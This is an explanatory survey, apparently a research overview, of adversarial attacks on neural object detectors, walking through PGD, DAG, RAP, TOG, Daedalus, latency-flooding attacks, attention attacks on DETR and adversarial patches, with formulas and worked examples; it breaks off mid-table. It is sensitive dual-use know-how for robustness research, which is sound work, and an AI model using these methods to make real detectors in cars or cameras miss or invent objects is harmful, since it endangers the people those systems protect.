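# White-box adversarial attacks on object detectors and the black-box exceptions

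## What does it mean to attack an object detector?

An object detector is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label and a surrounding rectangle for each object it finds. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, security cameras to find intruders, and factories to find faulty parts. Researchers have known since 2013 that small deliberate changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an image classifier mislabel it. Detectors have the same weakness. An attack on a detector changes the image so that the detector misses objects, reports objects that aren't there, or mislabels them.

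Most published attacks compute the adversarial change from the detector's own weights and gradients, so the attacker needs a full copy of the model. Researchers call this white-box access. Fewer papers study black-box attacks, which need less access. In both cases, the detector under attack is called the victim detector, and it has more components than a classifier.

### From pixels to a list of boxes

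For each object, a detector outputs a class such as "dog", four coordinates that define a rectangle around the object, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) represents this output as six numbers. The user picks a threshold, say 0.5, and ignores detections with scores below it.

Most designs detect objects in three steps. The network places many candidate boxes across the image. It then scores what each box contains and adjusts the edges to fit. Several neighbouring boxes usually cover the same object, so the last step removes the duplicates.

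That last step needs a measure of how much two boxes overlap, usually intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two 100-by-100-pixel squares, one shifted sideways from the other by 50 pixels, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000 in total, so their IoU is 0.33.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then works down the list. It keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the next remaining box. If three heavily overlapping boxes sit on one dog, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, NMS keeps only the first. But if an attacker pushes the first box's score down to 0.1, the detector still reports the dog, because no higher-scoring box now suppresses the one at 0.85.

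Detectors differ in how they produce candidates, and some attacks depend on the difference. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector with two stages. The first stage places nine template boxes, called anchors, at every position of a coarse grid, or roughly 20,000 anchors on an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. It gives each anchor an objectness score (object or background, no class yet). NMS with an IoU limit of 0.7 then reduces the anchors to about 2,000 proposals, and at test time the second stage classifies only the best 300 or so. An attacker can therefore target either stage, since an object without a surviving proposal never reaches the classifier.

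One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Its final score multiplies the confidence that the box holds an object by the probability of the class given an object. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72. Reducing the confidence to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.16, even though the class probability is still 0.8. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet. Detectors of its kind evaluate roughly 100,000 candidate locations. RetinaNet gives every anchor one score per class and has no separate objectness output, so an attack has to target the class scores instead.

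FCOS uses no anchors and predicts a box directly from each location of its feature maps. According to *LipSSD* (2026), it also outputs a "centre-ness" score, which estimates whether the location lies near the middle of an object, and works at five resolutions, with locations spaced from 8 to 128 pixels apart. An image of 800 by 1,024 pixels has about 17,000 locations in total. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) notes that FCOS still needs NMS to remove duplicate boxes.

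DETR uses neither anchors nor NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) built it on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and gave it 100 output slots, each of which holds either one object or "no object". Training pairs every true object with exactly one slot and penalises any other slot that predicts the same object, so the network learns to avoid duplicates without NMS. When Carion and colleagues added NMS anyway, accuracy at the last layers fell slightly because NMS deleted correct boxes. Attacks that work by confusing anchors or overloading NMS therefore have no such component to target in DETR.

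### The perturbation and the gradient step

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a grid of small numbers with the same shape as the image x. The attacker adds the two and submits x + δ. The perturbation budget ε limits the largest change to any single pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255; mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ bound. Cai and colleagues test budgets of 10, 20 and 30. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, and a budget of 10 lets every one of them move by up to 10 in either direction. (A patch follows another rule: the attacker may set its pixels to anything at all, but only inside one visible region.)

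The attacker finds good values for δ using the gradient of a loss function, as in training. The loss measures how far the detector's output is from a reference labelling. Training changes the weights to make the loss small, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, usually to make the loss large. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the 1.8 million values increases slightly. An attacker who has the weights can compute all of these rates in a single backward pass through the network.

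The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack on classifiers. Cai and colleagues write the same step for detectors. With step size α and true labelling y, it reads:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇L(x + δ, y) ), −ε, +ε )

For example, if a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 10 and the step size is 4, the value may end anywhere from 110 to 130. In the first round, the gradient at this pixel is +0.003. The sign operation keeps only the gradient's sign, so the value rises by the full step to 124. In the second round, the gradient is only +0.0007, but the value still rises by 4, to 128. The third gradient is also positive and would take the value to 132, so the clipping operation brings it back to 130, the most the budget allows. If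 the fourth gradient is negative, the value drops to 126. A separate clip keeps every pixel value within the legal range of 0 to 255, so a pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255.

To get a particular wrong answer rather than just any wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with the false labelling y* and changes the plus before α to a minus, so that the image moves towards one the detector would label as y*.

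An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of the full size ε. PGD's many small steps do better because the gradient changes as the image changes, but they may not find the worst possible perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so it is suggestive at most for detectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

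### Why a detector is a harder target than a classifier

A classifier produces one set of class scores per image. Lift one wrong class above the right one and the attack is over.

A detector has many candidates covering the same object, and training makes several of them respond. Ren and colleagues count any anchor whose IoU with the true box exceeds 0.7 as a correct match, and Lin and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5. To hide the dog, one perturbation has to push every such candidate below the detection threshold, including the ones that NMS would normally discard. Suppose twelve candidates cover the dog and the perturbation defeats each with a probability of 95%. If the twelve were independent, all of them would fail only 54% of the time. The attacker's real odds are probably better, because one perturbation acts on all the candidates and they share most of the network, but additional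 candidates still make the dog harder to hide.

Having many candidates makes it easier to invent objects. With 100,000 candidates on the image, a single one above the threshold is enough for a false detection. Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers when the goal is to hide or rename objects, but it is much less clear that they are harder when the goal is to cause false detections.

The loss also complicates the attack. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the typical training loss as a weighted sum of a class term for the label, an objectness term for whether an object is present, and a box term for the coordinates. An attacker who only raises the sum does not control which term rises. If only the box term rises, the boxes shift a little and the detector still reports a dog. The weights matter too. Redmon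 and colleagues multiply box errors by 5 and confidence errors on empty boxes by 0.5. Lin and colleagues shrink the loss on candidates that the network already gets right, a hundredfold for a candidate at a probability of 0.9. Presumably, then, the most confidently detected objects contribute least to the gradient when an attack on RetinaNet begins. The sign operation cannot correct this because it is applied after the contributions of all candidates have been summed.

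Losses also differ in size between detectors. On 500 images, Cai and colleagues found that YOLOv3's loss for a false target labelling was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. An attack that follows the gradient of the two losses added together is therefore, in effect, an attack on YOLOv3.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker can have one of three specific goals. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects that are there by lowering their objectness scores, or their class scores if the detector has no objectness score. A fabrication attack raises those scores on empty background until boxes appear. A mislabelling attack leaves the box roughly where it was and changes the class, for instance from "person" to "car", usually by minimising the training loss against the false label. Mislabelling is the most demanding of the three because the wrong class must score highest while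 the box stays in place.

Many papers use a less demanding, untargeted attack, which makes the output worse in whatever way is easiest. A few attacks have a different goal. For example, Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on speed, which fabricates so many boxes that NMS slows down and a real-time system falls behind.

Papers define "targeted" differently. Nguyen and colleagues count vanishing attacks as targeted, with "background" as the target. Cai and colleagues use the term only for attacks that aim for a chosen false label, and they describe both vanishing and untargeted attacks as easier.

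### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the detector's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the exact gradient. Anyone who downloads an open detector has white-box access to it. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the trained weights. A grey-box attacker trains or borrows a similar model, called a surrogate, and computes the perturbation on that.

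Black-box access covers everything from there down, and the difficulty of the attack depends heavily on what the victim model returns. In each query, the attacker submits an image and looks at the output. If the output includes confidence scores, the attacker can tell from a drop from 0.81 to 0.79 that the last change helped. In principle, the attacker could estimate the gradient this way, by changing one value at a time and noting how the score changes. That would take 1.8 million queries for one gradient on the image above, and Cai and colleagues estimate that even more efficient methods typically need hundreds or thousands of queries.

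If the output has boxes and labels but no scores, most changes to the image have no visible effect until one makes a box disappear or change its label. The coordinates may still shift by a pixel or two, which gives the attacker a faint signal that a classifier's bare label does not. The attacker with the least access cannot query the victim at all. In this pure transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate and applies it to the victim without feedback. Mądry and colleagues class transfer attacks as "zero order", meaning that the attacker never receives a gradient of the victim.

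"Query" also means different things in different papers. Cai and colleagues use it for one test of a finished adversarial image on the victim. Nguyen and colleagues also use it for white-box methods that compute the victim's gradient 50 to more than 600 times per image. Each gradient query gives the attacker far more information than a query that returns only a list of boxes.

### Two yardsticks that do not convert

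Papers mainly report results as attack success rate or mean average precision (mAP). Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieved its stated goal. mAP is the standard accuracy score for detectors, and a strong attack lowers it by a large amount.

To compute mAP, an evaluator takes one class, ranks all detections of it across the test set by confidence, and goes down the list. A detection is correct if its IoU with a true object of that class passes a threshold, often 0.5. At each point the evaluator notes the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean over classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that definitions differ. For example, Carion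 and colleagues list the same version of Faster R-CNN, tested on the same images, at 40.2 when averaged over thresholds and at 61.0 with the threshold at 0.5.

Suppose ten images each contain one dog, one car, one bicycle, one person and one chair, spaced well apart. The detector finds all fifty objects with a confidence of 0.9 and makes no mistakes, so its mAP is 100. The first of three attackers makes the detector label the dog as a horse in nine of the ten images. The second shifts every predicted box sideways by half its width and changes nothing else. The third lowers every confidence from 0.9 to 0.2, below the user's threshold of 0.5.

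| Attack | Images with dog renamed "horse" | Images with no box above 0.5 confidence | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Dog becomes horse in nine images | 90% | 0% | 82 |
| Every box shifts by half its width | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Every confidence drops to 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 100 |

The first attack affects only the dog class. Its average precision drops to about 0.1 while the other four classes stay at 1, so the mean is 0.82. The nine false horses do not lower the mean, since a class with no true examples in the test set is normally left out of it. The second attack reduces mAP to 0 because the boxes now have an IoU of 0.33 with the truth, but a person looking at the screen would still see every object correctly named. With an IoU threshold of 0.3, mAP would return to 1. The third attack leaves the user with no visible detections but does not change mAP, because evaluators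 keep low-scoring boxes and mAP depends on the ranking of the scores, not their absolute size. Carion and colleagues even replace DETR's "no object" answers with the runner-up class when they compute accuracy, which raises it by two points.

Success rates from different papers can't be compared directly either, because the papers define success differently. Cai and colleagues pick one object at random in each image, choose a false class that is absent from the scene, and count a success if the detector reports that class at an IoU above 0.3 with the object. Nguyen and colleagues cite a vanishing attack that counts as successful only when every box in the image is gone.

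Nguyen and colleagues note that papers also differ in the detectors attacked, the images used (a full dataset, a subset or a private collection), the classes under attack and the number of queries allowed. The budget varies as well. Ranking two attacks therefore takes an experiment that runs both on the same detectors under the same rules. Few people have done one, according to Nguyen and colleagues, because many researchers never release their code and the code that is released depends on incompatible software versions.

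## How do attacks that use the detector's own gradients work?

An attacker who has a detector's weights can compute gradients at any point in it, so they must choose which component to attack. The best-known whole-image attacks target the class scores of the region proposals, the network that generates those proposals, the complete training loss, or non-maximum suppression (NMS). Most of these attacks date from 2017 to 2020, and their results describe the detectors of those years. In 2026, researchers applied the same methods to transformer detectors and to detectors without NMS.

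### DAG: a wrong class for every proposal

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang et al., 2017) introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). DAG treats the second stage of Faster R-CNN as a classifier that runs once per proposal, and tries to make all of those classifications wrong at once.

DAG first picks a false class for each true one by shuffling the list of classes at random. In one image, every dog might become a horse and every car a bicycle. The loss adds up, over all proposals, how far the true class leads the false one:

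L = Σ ( f_true − f_false )

Here f is the raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities. (A probability close to 1 barely moves when the raw score changes, so its gradient would be close to zero.)

In each round, DAG finds the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, which Xie and colleagues call the active set. For those proposals only, it sums the gradients that raise the false score and lower the true one. It then rescales the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5:

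r = Σ ( ∇f_false − ∇f_true ),  step = 0.5 · r / max|r|

DAG adds the step to the image and starts the next round. It stops when the active set is empty or after 150 rounds.

Suppose an image had only two pixel values and two proposals. On the dog proposal, the dog score is 0.15 higher than the horse score, and the gradient of the horse score minus the dog score is (0.5, −0.4). On the car proposal, the car score is 0.40 higher than the bicycle score, and the corresponding gradient is (0.3, 0.6). For simplicity, assume both gradients stay constant.

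Both proposals are active in round one. Their gradients add up to (0.8, 0.2), which DAG rescales to a step of (0.5, 0.125). This step raises the score of "horse" relative to "dog" by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.20, so "horse" now scores higher. It raises "bicycle" relative to "car" by 0.225, but "car" still scores higher. In round two only the car proposal is active, so its gradient alone determines the step, (0.25, 0.5). This step raises "bicycle" by another 0.375, which puts it above "car", but it also lowers "horse" relative to "dog" by 0.075, so "dog" scores higher again.

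| | Dog proposal | Car proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | dog leads by 0.15 | car leads by 0.40 |
| After round one | horse leads by 0.05 | car leads by 0.175 |
| After round two | dog leads by 0.025 | bicycle leads by 0.20 |
| After round three | horse leads by 0.385 | bicycle leads by 0.11 |

DAG rebuilds the active set every round, so the recovered dog proposal returns to the set and DAG attacks it again in round three. After that the set is empty and DAG stops.

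PGD's sign operation would have moved both pixel values by the same amount in round one, whereas DAG moves them in proportion to their gradients. DAG also has no perturbation budget, but the change stays small because the steps are small and the attack stops early. On Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone (the feature-extracting part of the network), DAG needed 41 rounds on average, and 41 steps of at most 0.5 can change a pixel value by at most 20.5.

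DAG's main weakness is that its loss covers only the proposals from the original image. The perturbed image may produce other proposals, and the detector may classify those correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU limit of the proposal network's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the perturbation, which left about 3,000 proposals per image instead of 300. With that many proposals, almost any box the detector later proposes lies within a few pixels of one the attack has already targeted.

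Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes. The attack reduced the VGG-16 detector's mAP from 69.14 to 5.92, and that of a version trained on more images from 72.07 to 3.36. Fewer than 1% of images still had active proposals after 150 rounds. As a control, the researchers shuffled the rows and columns of the finished perturbations, and the first detector's mAP fell only to 68.68. The damage therefore comes from the pattern of the perturbation and has little to do with the amount of noise. The perturbations did far less damage to detectors with a different backbone.

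Papers classify DAG differently. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) describes it as the first targeted attack on detectors because it aims at specific false labels. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, call it untargeted because it picks those labels at random. They also classify it as an attack on two-stage detectors only, since it needs the proposal network to supply a dense set of boxes. The loss only requires class scores for a list of boxes, so in principle an attacker could sum it over the anchors of a one-stage detector. Xie and colleagues, however, tested it on Faster R-CNN and a closely related detector.

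### RAP: no usable proposals

DAG leaves the proposal network alone. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attack it directly, so that no good proposal reaches the second stage. Their method, Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP), considers the proposals that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and have an objectness score s above 0.4. It minimises the sum of two losses over them:

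L_label = Σ log(s)

L_shape = Σ [ (Δx − τ)² + (Δy − τ)² + (Δw − τ)² + (Δh − τ)² ]

The label loss lowers the objectness score. The network uses four offsets to fit an anchor to an object, and the shape loss pulls each of them towards τ, which Li and colleagues set to 100,000, far too large for a real offset. As a result, even a proposal that keeps its high score has its box in the wrong place.

The gradients of these two losses differ greatly in size. The label loss has a gradient of 1 − s on the proposal's raw score, where s is the proposal's objectness, so the gradient is only 0.01 when the objectness is 0.99. The shape loss has a gradient of about 200,000 on an offset near zero. If the attacker adds the two losses, as the formula does, the shape loss should determine nearly the whole direction of the step. RAP would then work mostly by displacing boxes, with little contribution from lowering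 scores.

Each step has a fixed length, measured over the whole image. RAP stops after 210 rounds, or earlier if no qualifying proposal is left or the image becomes too noisy. Li and colleagues count an image as too noisy when its peak signal-to-noise ratio falls below 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 in each pixel value. In their experiments, every run lasted the full 210 rounds and stayed above 30 decibels.

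On 3,000 random validation images from COCO 2014, a dataset with 80 object classes, RAP lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 59.2 to 5.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Detectors with the deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 backbones lost somewhat less, falling from 63.5 to 16.8 and from 64.8 to 17.3. Random noise lowered the mAP of every detector by less than one point.

The attacker needs the weights of a proposal network to compute RAP's gradient, so RAP is a white-box attack on the detector that contains that network and a transfer attack on any other. Li and colleagues describe it as a black-box method because many detectors share the same few proposal networks. RAP can't attack one-stage detectors, since they have no proposal network.

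### TOG: the training loss with altered targets

Every trained detector has a training loss, whatever its architecture. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) use this loss unchanged in their Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient attacks (TOG) and change only the labelling that it compares the output with. TOG takes ten PGD sign steps, with a step size of 2 and a perturbation budget of 8.

YOLOv3's loss splits the objectness term in two, one for the boxes that hold an object and one for the boxes that don't. The box and class terms count only for boxes that hold an object. TOG gets its three targeted attacks by choosing the labelling and the direction:

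- For a vanishing attack, the labelling is empty and TOG minimises the loss.
- For a mislabelling attack, the labelling is the detector's own output with false classes, and TOG again minimises the loss.
- For a fabrication attack, the labelling is the detector's own output unchanged, and TOG maximises the loss.

TOG's vanishing attack uses an empty labelling, in which no box holds an object, so three of the four loss terms disappear. The remaining term penalises objectness in empty boxes and equals −log(1 − s) for each box. Its gradient with respect to the raw score is s, so a box with an objectness of 0.99 gets a gradient of magnitude 0.99, compared with 0.01 under RAP's label loss. Both losses lower the same score, but TOG concentrates on the boxes with the highest objectness, which are the ones a vanishing attack has to remove.

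The original fabrication attack maximises the whole loss, which raises the objectness of empty boxes but also lowers the objectness of real objects and distorts their boxes and classes. In their later comparison, Chow and colleagues give a different fabrication formula that maximises only the objectness penalty against an empty labelling, which raises the score of every box, including the real ones. Their untargeted attack in that comparison uses nearly the original fabrication formula, with the true labels in place of the detector's output. Results labelled "TOG fabrication" in different papers may therefore come from different formulas.

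Chow and colleagues tested TOG on two versions of YOLOv3 and two of SSD, another one-stage detector. These are the mAP values, with the least likely class as the false label for the mislabelling attack:

| Detector and dataset | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone (VOC) | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet backbone (VOC) | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 0.45 |
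| SSD300 (VOC) | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 0.78 |
| SSD512 (VOC) | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 0.77 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 backbone (COCO) | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 0.90 |

The vanishing attack leaves SSD with 5.58 to 9.90 points and YOLOv3 with less than one, probably because SSD has no separate objectness score, so the attack has to target the class scores.

mAP doesn't measure whether an attack reached its stated goal, so Chow and colleagues define a separate success rate for each goal in their later comparison. A mislabelling attack succeeds on an object only if the detector reports the chosen false class in roughly the original place.

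### Daedalus: nothing for NMS to delete

An attacker can't take a useful gradient through NMS's sorting and deleting. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) attacks the input to NMS instead. If all boxes are too small to overlap, NMS has nothing to delete. For example, two 100-pixel squares whose centres lie 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 removes one of them. If the attack shrinks both to 10 pixels, they don't touch and the detector reports both.

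The boxes also need enough confidence to get past the detection threshold. Wang and colleagues tried three losses that all push confidence towards 1 and differ in how they reduce overlap. Minimising the IoU of every pair of boxes is the most direct way, but YOLOv3 produces 10,647 boxes and therefore nearly 57 million possible pairs. This took 2,376 seconds per image. Shrinking the boxes and pushing their centres apart took 1,549 seconds. Only shrinking them took 1,337 seconds:

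L = average of [ (confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)² ]

This simplest loss also worked best. When Wang and colleagues required the loss to fall by 60%, the simplest version succeeded on all ten test images and the pairwise version on four.

Daedalus has no fixed budget either. It minimises the perturbation's size and the loss together, searching for the right balance between them. Strengthening the attack by raising the required fall from 10% to 90% increased the average perturbation size about 110-fold.

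On YOLOv3 with COCO images, Daedalus reduced mAP from 45–59 to 0–17.8, depending on the settings. In the strongest attacks, 99.9% of the reported boxes were false. Most settings were tested on only 10 images and a few on 100, far fewer than the thousands used to test DAG and TOG. The attack also worked on SSD and RetinaNet, and against soft-NMS, a variant that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. It should work on any detector that computes its boxes differentiably and then relies on NMS.

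### Attacks that slow the system down

Flooding NMS with boxes also makes it slow. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, made this slowdown the goal of the attack. In the worst case, NMS compares each box with all the remaining ones and deletes none. The list then shrinks by one box per round, so NMS makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the number of boxes, not factorially as Shapira and colleagues state. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, measured quadratic growth.

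Phantom Sponges adds up three losses. One raises the confidence of boxes below the threshold, one shrinks boxes, and one preserves the original detections so that nobody notices the attack. This produces a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every frame. On driving videos, it raised YOLOv5's processing time from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds per frame, or from about 40 frames per second to 16.

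That result used a setting with no weight on the original detections. In tests on still images with this setting, only 18% of the original objects survived, which makes the attack easy to notice. With a smaller perturbation and some weight on the original objects, 77% survived, but NMS time rose from 2.2 to only 13 milliseconds, compared with 37 in the first setting. Later work seems to have improved this trade-off. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the Groundswell method increases the number of boxes that reach NMS on YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000 while preserving the original detections.

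Chen and colleagues found that sending more boxes into NMS could increase its running time up to 20 times, while preventing NMS from deleting those boxes only doubled it. They therefore simplified the loss to raise confidence and ignore box size and overlap. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for cameras and robots, the attack made YOLOv5s take about 13 times as long as usual per image. For over 90% of images, more than 20,000 of the 25,200 possible boxes reached NMS.

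Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested three detectors that no longer use NMS: YOLOv10, YOLO26 and the transformer RT-DETR. Their time per frame stayed within 1% of normal under attack. But in a car, the detector usually passes its boxes to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame and has to compare every new box with every object it already follows. Gu and colleagues flooded the tracker with false boxes spread across the image.

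A universal perturbation with a budget of 8 made the detector and tracker together take 1.47 times as long with YOLOv10, 1.18 times with YOLO26 and 1.09 times with RT-DETR. The standard tracker never missed its deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. Raising the budget to 32 increased the YOLOv10 slowdown to 6.9 times, with 62% of deadlines missed, but a perturbation that large is much easier to see. Removing NMS therefore protects the detector, and an attacker who stays within the usual budget gains little by targeting the tracker instead.

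### Attention in transformer detectors

DETR and related detectors have no proposal network or NMS, so RAP and Daedalus don't apply to them, and DAG lacks its dense set of proposals. These detectors use attention layers, in which each part of the image draws information from other parts. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes a white-box attack on the attention in the encoder, the half of the transformer that processes the image, and the version for DETR disperses that attention.

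With a perturbation budget of 8 and ten iterations, the attack reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97. AFOG reduced it to 4.1 under the same conditions. *Corrupting Attention* names AFOG as the only earlier method to bring DETR near collapse. TOG used the same budget and number of iterations in 2020, so a near-total white-box attack still takes about the same budget and number of iterations, even though the detectors have changed. However, TOG was tested on other detectors and datasets, so its results don't show which of these methods is stronger.

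### What one image costs

Each round of these attacks requires a forward and a backward pass through the detector. According to the original papers, DAG takes 41 to 47 rounds on average, RAP 210 and TOG 10. The times in those papers come from different machines, so the fairest comparison is from Chow and colleagues, who ran all three attacks on the same Faster R-CNN and the full VOC test set. SSIM measures how similar two images look and equals 1 for identical images.

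| Attack | mAP | Seconds per image | Largest change to a pixel value | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| TOG (untargeted) | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 | 0.994 |

TOG is the fastest attack and leaves the detector with the lowest mAP. But Chow and colleagues designed TOG, and it alters about 98% of the pixels, compared with roughly half for DAG and RAP. An attacker who cares most about avoiding notice would still choose DAG, even though it takes six seconds longer. The differences in mAP matter little, because a detector is useless at either 4.78 or 2.64.

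Daedalus takes 1,337 seconds (about 22 minutes) per image on a single graphics card, while TOG's untargeted attack on YOLOv3 takes about one second.

None of these attacks could keep up with live video on the hardware of the time. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and even TOG's vanishing attack on the small version of YOLOv3 takes 370 milliseconds. A universal perturbation is fast enough because it is trained in advance. Chow and colleagues trained one for the same detector in 8 hours on 12,800 images, and applying it then took 1.4 milliseconds per image. In 8 hours, the vanishing attack could process about 78,000 frames, or 43 minutes of video, so the universal perturbation takes less total computing time for any video longer than that.

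It is also weaker. The universal perturbation left YOLOv3 with an mAP of 14.16 to 20.44 on VOC, and SSD512 with 46.17, whereas the per-image vanishing attack left them with less than 1 and with 9.90. Chow and colleagues call it a black-box attack because the attacker needs no access when applying it. Computing it still took the victim's gradients, so by the usual definition it is a white-box attack with the expensive part done in advance. (A trained perturbation generator also does its expensive work beforehand, but produces a new perturbation for each image.)

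### Which steps fail without gradients

An attacker without the weights can still shuffle the class labels, clip the perturbation to the budget and check whether the detector's output has changed, because none of these requires a gradient. The hard part is finding the direction of each step. On a 1,000 by 600 image, estimating it by changing one value at a time would take about 18 million queries for TOG's ten rounds and 75 million for an average DAG attack.

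These attacks require the attacker to compute the loss, which is usually impossible with only query access to the detector. DAG needs class scores for up to 3,000 proposals, and RAP needs objectness scores and offsets from the middle of the network. Daedalus and the latency attacks have to raise the confidence of boxes that start below the threshold. A deployed detector returns only the boxes that survive the threshold and NMS, so an attacker who can only query it never sees most of the values needed to compute these losses.

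The final processing steps also hinder attackers who have the weights. The standard software for the detectors in *TrackFlood* returns only finished detections, without gradients, so Gu and colleagues had to extract the raw confidence scores from inside the network. A count of boxes above a threshold of 0.25 changes only in jumps, so they replaced it with a smooth curve, on which a confidence of 0.24 counts as 0.38 of a box and one of 0.26 as 0.62. The gradient then shows which boxes are close to crossing the threshold.

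Access to the weights helps with latency attacks too. Anyone who can query a system can time its answers, but Chen and colleagues point out that processing time also depends on scheduling and memory, so an attacker who sees a slower answer can't easily tell whether the image or the machine caused it. An attacker with the weights can maximise the confidence scores instead of relying on timing.

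## How do adversarial patches use the same access, and do they transfer?

DAG, RAP and TOG change pixels all over the image, so the attacker has to edit the picture after the camera takes it and before the detector receives it. A patch is a visible pattern that can be placed in the scene, on a poster or a shirt, so the camera records it and the attacker doesn't have to edit the picture. Most researchers still compute the pattern from a detector's gradients, but some patches are made using only queries, such as PatchBandit in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026).

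### A small area instead of a small change

An adversarial patch is limited in area, but not in how much it can change each pixel. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) used patches of 80 to 120 pixels a side on 416 by 416 images, or 4% to 8% of the area.

A patch can affect objects it doesn't touch because each of a detector's outputs depends on a large part of the image, called its receptive field. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN are harder to attack. They attribute this partly to smaller receptive fields, which limit how far a local change can reach.

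Like a universal perturbation, a printed patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so the attacker optimises it over many training images. In each round, the attacker pastes the patch into a batch of these images, averages the gradient of the loss over the batch, and changes only the patch's pixels.

The pattern also has to work from different angles and in different light. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the usual solution, expectation over transformation, and demonstrated it with physical 3D objects that fooled classifiers. It applies random transformations during the optimisation and minimises the average loss:

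P* = argmin E[ L( A(P, x, t) ) ]

Here A pastes patch P into image x after a random transformation t, and E is the average over images and transformations. Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's confidence to 0.05 from straight ahead but only to 0.90 when tilted, while another lowers it to 0.30 in both cases. If the loss is the confidence and both views are equally common, the first pattern has an average loss of 0.475 and the second 0.30. Minimising the average loss therefore favours the second pattern, even though the first lowers confidence more from straight ahead.

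### DPatch and its impossible colours

*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Its false labelling contains one object, the patch itself, with a class such as "tv". Minimising the training loss against this labelling should produce a patch that the detector reports instead of any other object in the image.

On VOC 2007, a "tv" patch of only 20 by 20 pixels reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 0.98. The effect depended heavily on the patch's class. After 200,000 rounds each, mAP was 0.38 with a "cow" patch and 33.50 with a "boat" patch.

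DPatch appeared to transfer almost perfectly between detectors. A patch trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72, and one trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's to 0.02, lower than the 1.85 from a targeted patch trained on YOLO itself. Liu and colleagues therefore call DPatch a black-box attack, but like RAP, it needs the gradients of one detector and is a transfer attack on any other.

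Lee and Kolter found a serious flaw in these results: DPatch never clips its pixels to the legal range. A value of 400 or −90 is not a colour, so no screen, printer or image file can reproduce such a patch. They compared DPatch with their own method on YOLOv3 and COCO, first without clipping and then with it:

| Patch | mAP, no clipping, patch fixed in one corner | mAP, clipped, patch at random positions |
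|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 55.4 |
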